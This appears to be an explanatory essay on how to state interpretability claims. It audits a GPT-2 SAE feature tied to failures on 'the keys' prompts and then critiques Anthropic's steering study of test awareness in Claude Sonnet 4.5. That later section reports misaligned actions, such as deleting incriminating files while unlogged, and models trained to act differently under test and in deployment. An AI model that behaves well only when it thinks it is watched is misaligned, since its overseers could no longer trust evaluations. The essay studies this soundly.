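*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes. It used the name-completion task from the patching dispute, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The 300 prompts combined four sentence templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model got 239 right, or 79.7%.

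They used a public SAE with 24,576 features at layer 8 and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of a prompt. Feature 17,491 differed most between the two groups, with an average of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. That gives a Cohen's d of +2.93, and the difference remained highly significant after correction for testing every feature. Its public label is "cryptographic keys", and the automated score for that label is 96 out of 100. At this point the evidence allows:

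> "In these 300 prompts, feature 17,491 was far more active on failures than on successes (d = 2.93), the largest difference among 24,576 features."

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that "the keys" activates a cryptography concept, which then disrupts the model's choice of name. They split the prompts by object. The feature was active on 45 prompts, matching the number that contained "the keys", and was essentially inactive on the rest. The model failed on 42 of those 45 (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

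We can use these counts to calculate d for the word alone. A variable that is 1 when the object is "the keys" and 0 otherwise has a d of 2.91, almost the same as the feature's. The sentences have nothing to do with encryption, so the label is also too narrow.

> "In this corpus, feature 17,491 is active when the object is 'the keys', and GPT-2 small fails on most of those prompts."

To test whether the feature causes the failures, they ablated it at every token of the 45 prompts while keeping the reconstruction error. Correct answers fell from three (6.7%) to two (4.4%). The 95% interval for accuracy after ablation is about 1% to 15%, so the ablation left accuracy far below the 92.5% on other objects.

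*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, measures this with a necessity score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the behaviour's rate after ablation to its rate before. Here the behaviour is failure, so the score is 1 − 95.6/93.3 = −0.02. A score of 1 would mean that ablation eliminated the failures.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature is "not a sufficient cause at this layer", but ablating a feature tests whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, they could have added the feature to prompts about a drink or a book, at the strength it reaches on "the keys", and checked whether the model began to fail. They accept that several features together, or an earlier layer, might be responsible.

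> "Ablating feature 17,491 alone at layer 8 did not restore accuracy on the 'keys' prompts."

Next, they trained classifiers to predict failure and scored them by cross-validation:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The word "keys", present or absent (calculated from the counts) | 0.838 |
| Feature 17,491 | 0.839 |
| Top 100 SAE features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
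| Raw activations | 0.929 |

The best single feature does no better than checking for the word. The differences among the last three rows are well within the spread between test folds. The researchers also seem to have ranked the features on all 300 prompts before splitting the prompts for cross-validation, which would inflate the top-100 score.

> "Layer 8 activations predict failure on held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, and the SAE features give no detectable improvement."

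Finally, they repeated the search with five random seeds. Feature 17,491 came top only once, in the original run. The seeds drew new prompts but did not retrain the SAE, so this did not test whether another SAE would contain the feature. The three features that came top in the other four runs had all been in the original top five, with d between 2.78 and 2.90. Without the "keys" prompts, the largest d for any feature was about 1.40, so these features also got much of their score from the same 45 prompts. The ranking probably changed because several features carry the same signal, which is also a good reason not to expect a large effect from ablating just one of them.

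> "Several features distinguish the 'keys' prompts about equally well, and which one ranks first depends on the prompts."

The effect of the word "keys" held up much better. In the original run, failures were 86 percentage points more common with "the keys" than with other objects (95% interval 74 to 91). Across the five runs, the model failed on 75% to 93.3% of the "keys" prompts and roughly 4% to 8% of the others. The smallest gap in any run was therefore about 70 points, so "over 80 points" describes the original run better than it describes all five.

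We should also be careful with the word "failure", because the scoring counts any first word other than the expected name as one. "Gave the keys to the" fails just as "gave the keys to John" does, so the model may often have continued with an ordinary phrase rather than the wrong name. The prediction sheet that Moghadasi and Ghaderi released should make this easy to check.

> "With 'the keys' as the object, GPT-2 small was 86 points less likely to continue with the expected name. We have not identified the mechanism."

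### A template for reporting a claim

The same nine items would have made each of these limits visible from the start. Here they are for the ablation:

| Item | Entry for the GPT-2 ablation |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Layer | Input to layer 8, every token |
| SAE | Public residual-stream SAE with 24,576 features |
| Selection of the feature | Largest difference between failures and successes on the same 300 prompts |
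| Data | The 45 generated prompts with "the keys" |
| Test | Ablation to zero, keeping the reconstruction error |
| Control | No other features ablated; no edit known to restore accuracy |
| Effect size and interval | 3 of 45 right before, 2 of 45 after; 4.4% (95% interval 1% to 15%) |
| Not tested | Similar features together, earlier layers, adding the feature to other prompts, other SAEs |

The last row matters most when someone quotes the result without the rest of the paper. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* has a similar line for untested dimensions and lists further experiments that would raise the verdict.

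Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would have a causal claim also state the assumptions that connect the test to the conclusion, and what follows if they are false. The simplest reading of the ablation assumes that no other feature does the same job. If that is false, we can't tell from the result whether the "keys" signal causes the failures. Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers. They chose those papers deliberately, but a second audit of 30 papers, coded by two people, also found none.

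### Four overclaims rewritten

The numbers below are invented. Assume that each paper has already named its model, layer and SAE.

| Overclaim | Rewritten with the template |
|---|---|
| Meaning: "This is the model's deception feature." | "We chose this feature from 16,000 on separate texts. It was active on 62% of 400 new passages in which someone lies (95% interval 57% to 67%) and on 9% of 400 in which someone is honestly mistaken. We did not test whether it is active when the model itself deceives." |
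| Effect: "This feature controls refusal." | "We chose the feature and its strength on separate prompts. Steering raised refusals of 200 harmful requests from 12% to 41% (increase 29 points, interval 21 to 37). None of 99 random directions of the same size took the rate above 18%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2% to 11%. We did not test whether the model uses the feature when nobody steers it." |
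| Recovery: "The SAE found the model's true feature for negation." | "We picked this feature from one SAE by its description. Nine of ten new SAEs, trained from different random starts, had a feature with a similar direction and activity (90%, interval 60% to 98%). None of ten SAEs trained on a randomised model did. We did not test whether the model represents negation as a single variable." |
| Removal: "We erased the model's knowledge of the subject." | "We ablated 20 features chosen on separate questions. Accuracy on 300 new questions fell from 71% to 27%, where guessing gives 25% (drop 44 points, interval 37 to 51). Ablating 20 unrelated features lowered it by 2 points. After fine-tuning on 50 other questions, accuracy returned to 58%, compared with 31% for a model that never learned the subject. We did not test later layers." |

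In the last example, the template changes the conclusion as well as the wording, from "erased" to "suppressed".

### Inhibiting features to check a safety conclusion

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a safety assessment that used features. The model behaved well in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaves well only because it suspects a test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

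The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none. The researchers then steered against 14 directions that they suspected of representing awareness of being tested:

- four SAE features that had become more active on such tests during training, such as one for fake or suspicious content
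- six more SAE features, picked by looser methods
- four directions made by subtracting the activations on contrasting prompts, such as "real scenario" and "fictional scenario".

Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Some also caused misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1% to 5%, with a maximum of 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features with the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced the mentions less and caused no misaligned actions.

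This control is good evidence against the idea that any equally large edit makes the model misbehave, but it tested only ten features, and zero in ten is compatible with up to about 26% of random features having the effect. The four contrast directions varied in length, so the control doesn't match them. Anthropic also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly damaging the text, and excluded garbled answers. If 9 of 100 answers were misaligned, the interval for the increase would be about 3 to 16 percentage points, without allowing for the choice of the best of 14 directions.

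The effect also depended on the test. It was one or a few cases in 50 for research sabotage, and zero for financial crimes.

The researchers went beyond steering by checking unedited runs. They drew ten answers to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned behaviour weakly, but better than chance. This is some evidence that the features matter in ordinary processing. Anthropic acknowledges that the mechanism is unknown and that a direction might combine awareness of testing with something about ethics. The evidence supports this wording:

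> "We chose 14 directions for their link to awareness of testing. Inhibiting some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions on 100 invented scenarios from 0% to at most 8–9%. Ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen features had no such effect. We did not rule out that the directions also affect ethical behaviour."

Anthropic also reaches the more reassuring conclusion that awareness of testing doesn't fully account for the model's good behaviour, partly because the edited model still misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11%. But this assumes that the edits suppressed most of the awareness. If much of it remained in other features, an unaware model might behave worse than these results suggest.

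Later results leave the same question open. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua, an outside researcher working on similar experiments, notes that steering Claude Opus 4.5 in this way reduced its mentions of testing but had little effect on misalignment. He suspects that the newer model relies less on recognising tests, though he isn't very confident. He would also like to see the mentions reduced to zero, but a commenter objects that this could happen because steering suppresses the model's tendency to talk about tests without removing its awareness of them.

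### How strict a claim needs to be

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing to demand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pragmatic view that judges work by its results on well-chosen tasks. It argues in response that success on a task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. For example, the "living room" feature's score on English text couldn't reveal that the feature did not activate on French text.

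Lin and Liu are stricter, writing that "validation is not identification". In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, test it blind on models they haven't used, and then run controlled edits at several strengths.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what the claim is for. In exploratory work, a wrong hypothesis does little harm if the next step is to test it. The GPT-2 audit took about twenty minutes on a laptop, and its first explanation was probably wrong, yet it led to a large, repeatable effect of one word. Requiring a full validity audit before anyone could mention feature 17,491 would have gained nothing, but publishing the cryptography explanation as a finding would still have been a mistake.

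A safety decision depends on how often the method gives the wrong answer. Suppose a feature used as a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, it catches 90 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. That may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review, but not for suspending accounts automatically. None of the proposals discussed here sets a required error rate for safety decisions, which would have to depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

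A very small p-value doesn't provide this error rate. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a strict correction for multiple tests, and 146 features still passed. When they left out the "keys" prompts, only five passed. As with the features that respond to "wait", the correlation was real, so a stricter threshold would not have corrected the explanation.

Researchers could estimate the error rate of inhibition tests like Anthropic's by running them on models with a known problem. Hua and his collaborators have trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, then used steering to bring out the deployment behaviour. If a method exposed the hidden behaviour in 19 of 20 such models, its miss rate could still be as high as about 24%. Planted behaviour may also be easier to expose than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Even with these limits, the estimate would let a developer say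 how much reassurance a negative result gives.

Critical audits need the same care, especially if they cover a few features or a toy model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi draw the general conclusion that sparse-feature audits find "correlates, not causes", although they ablated only one feature, at one layer of one small model. They list most of these limits themselves. With the template, their negative result would read: "Ablating only the feature most associated with failure in our first set of prompts did not restore accuracy. We did not test other features, layers, models or tasks."
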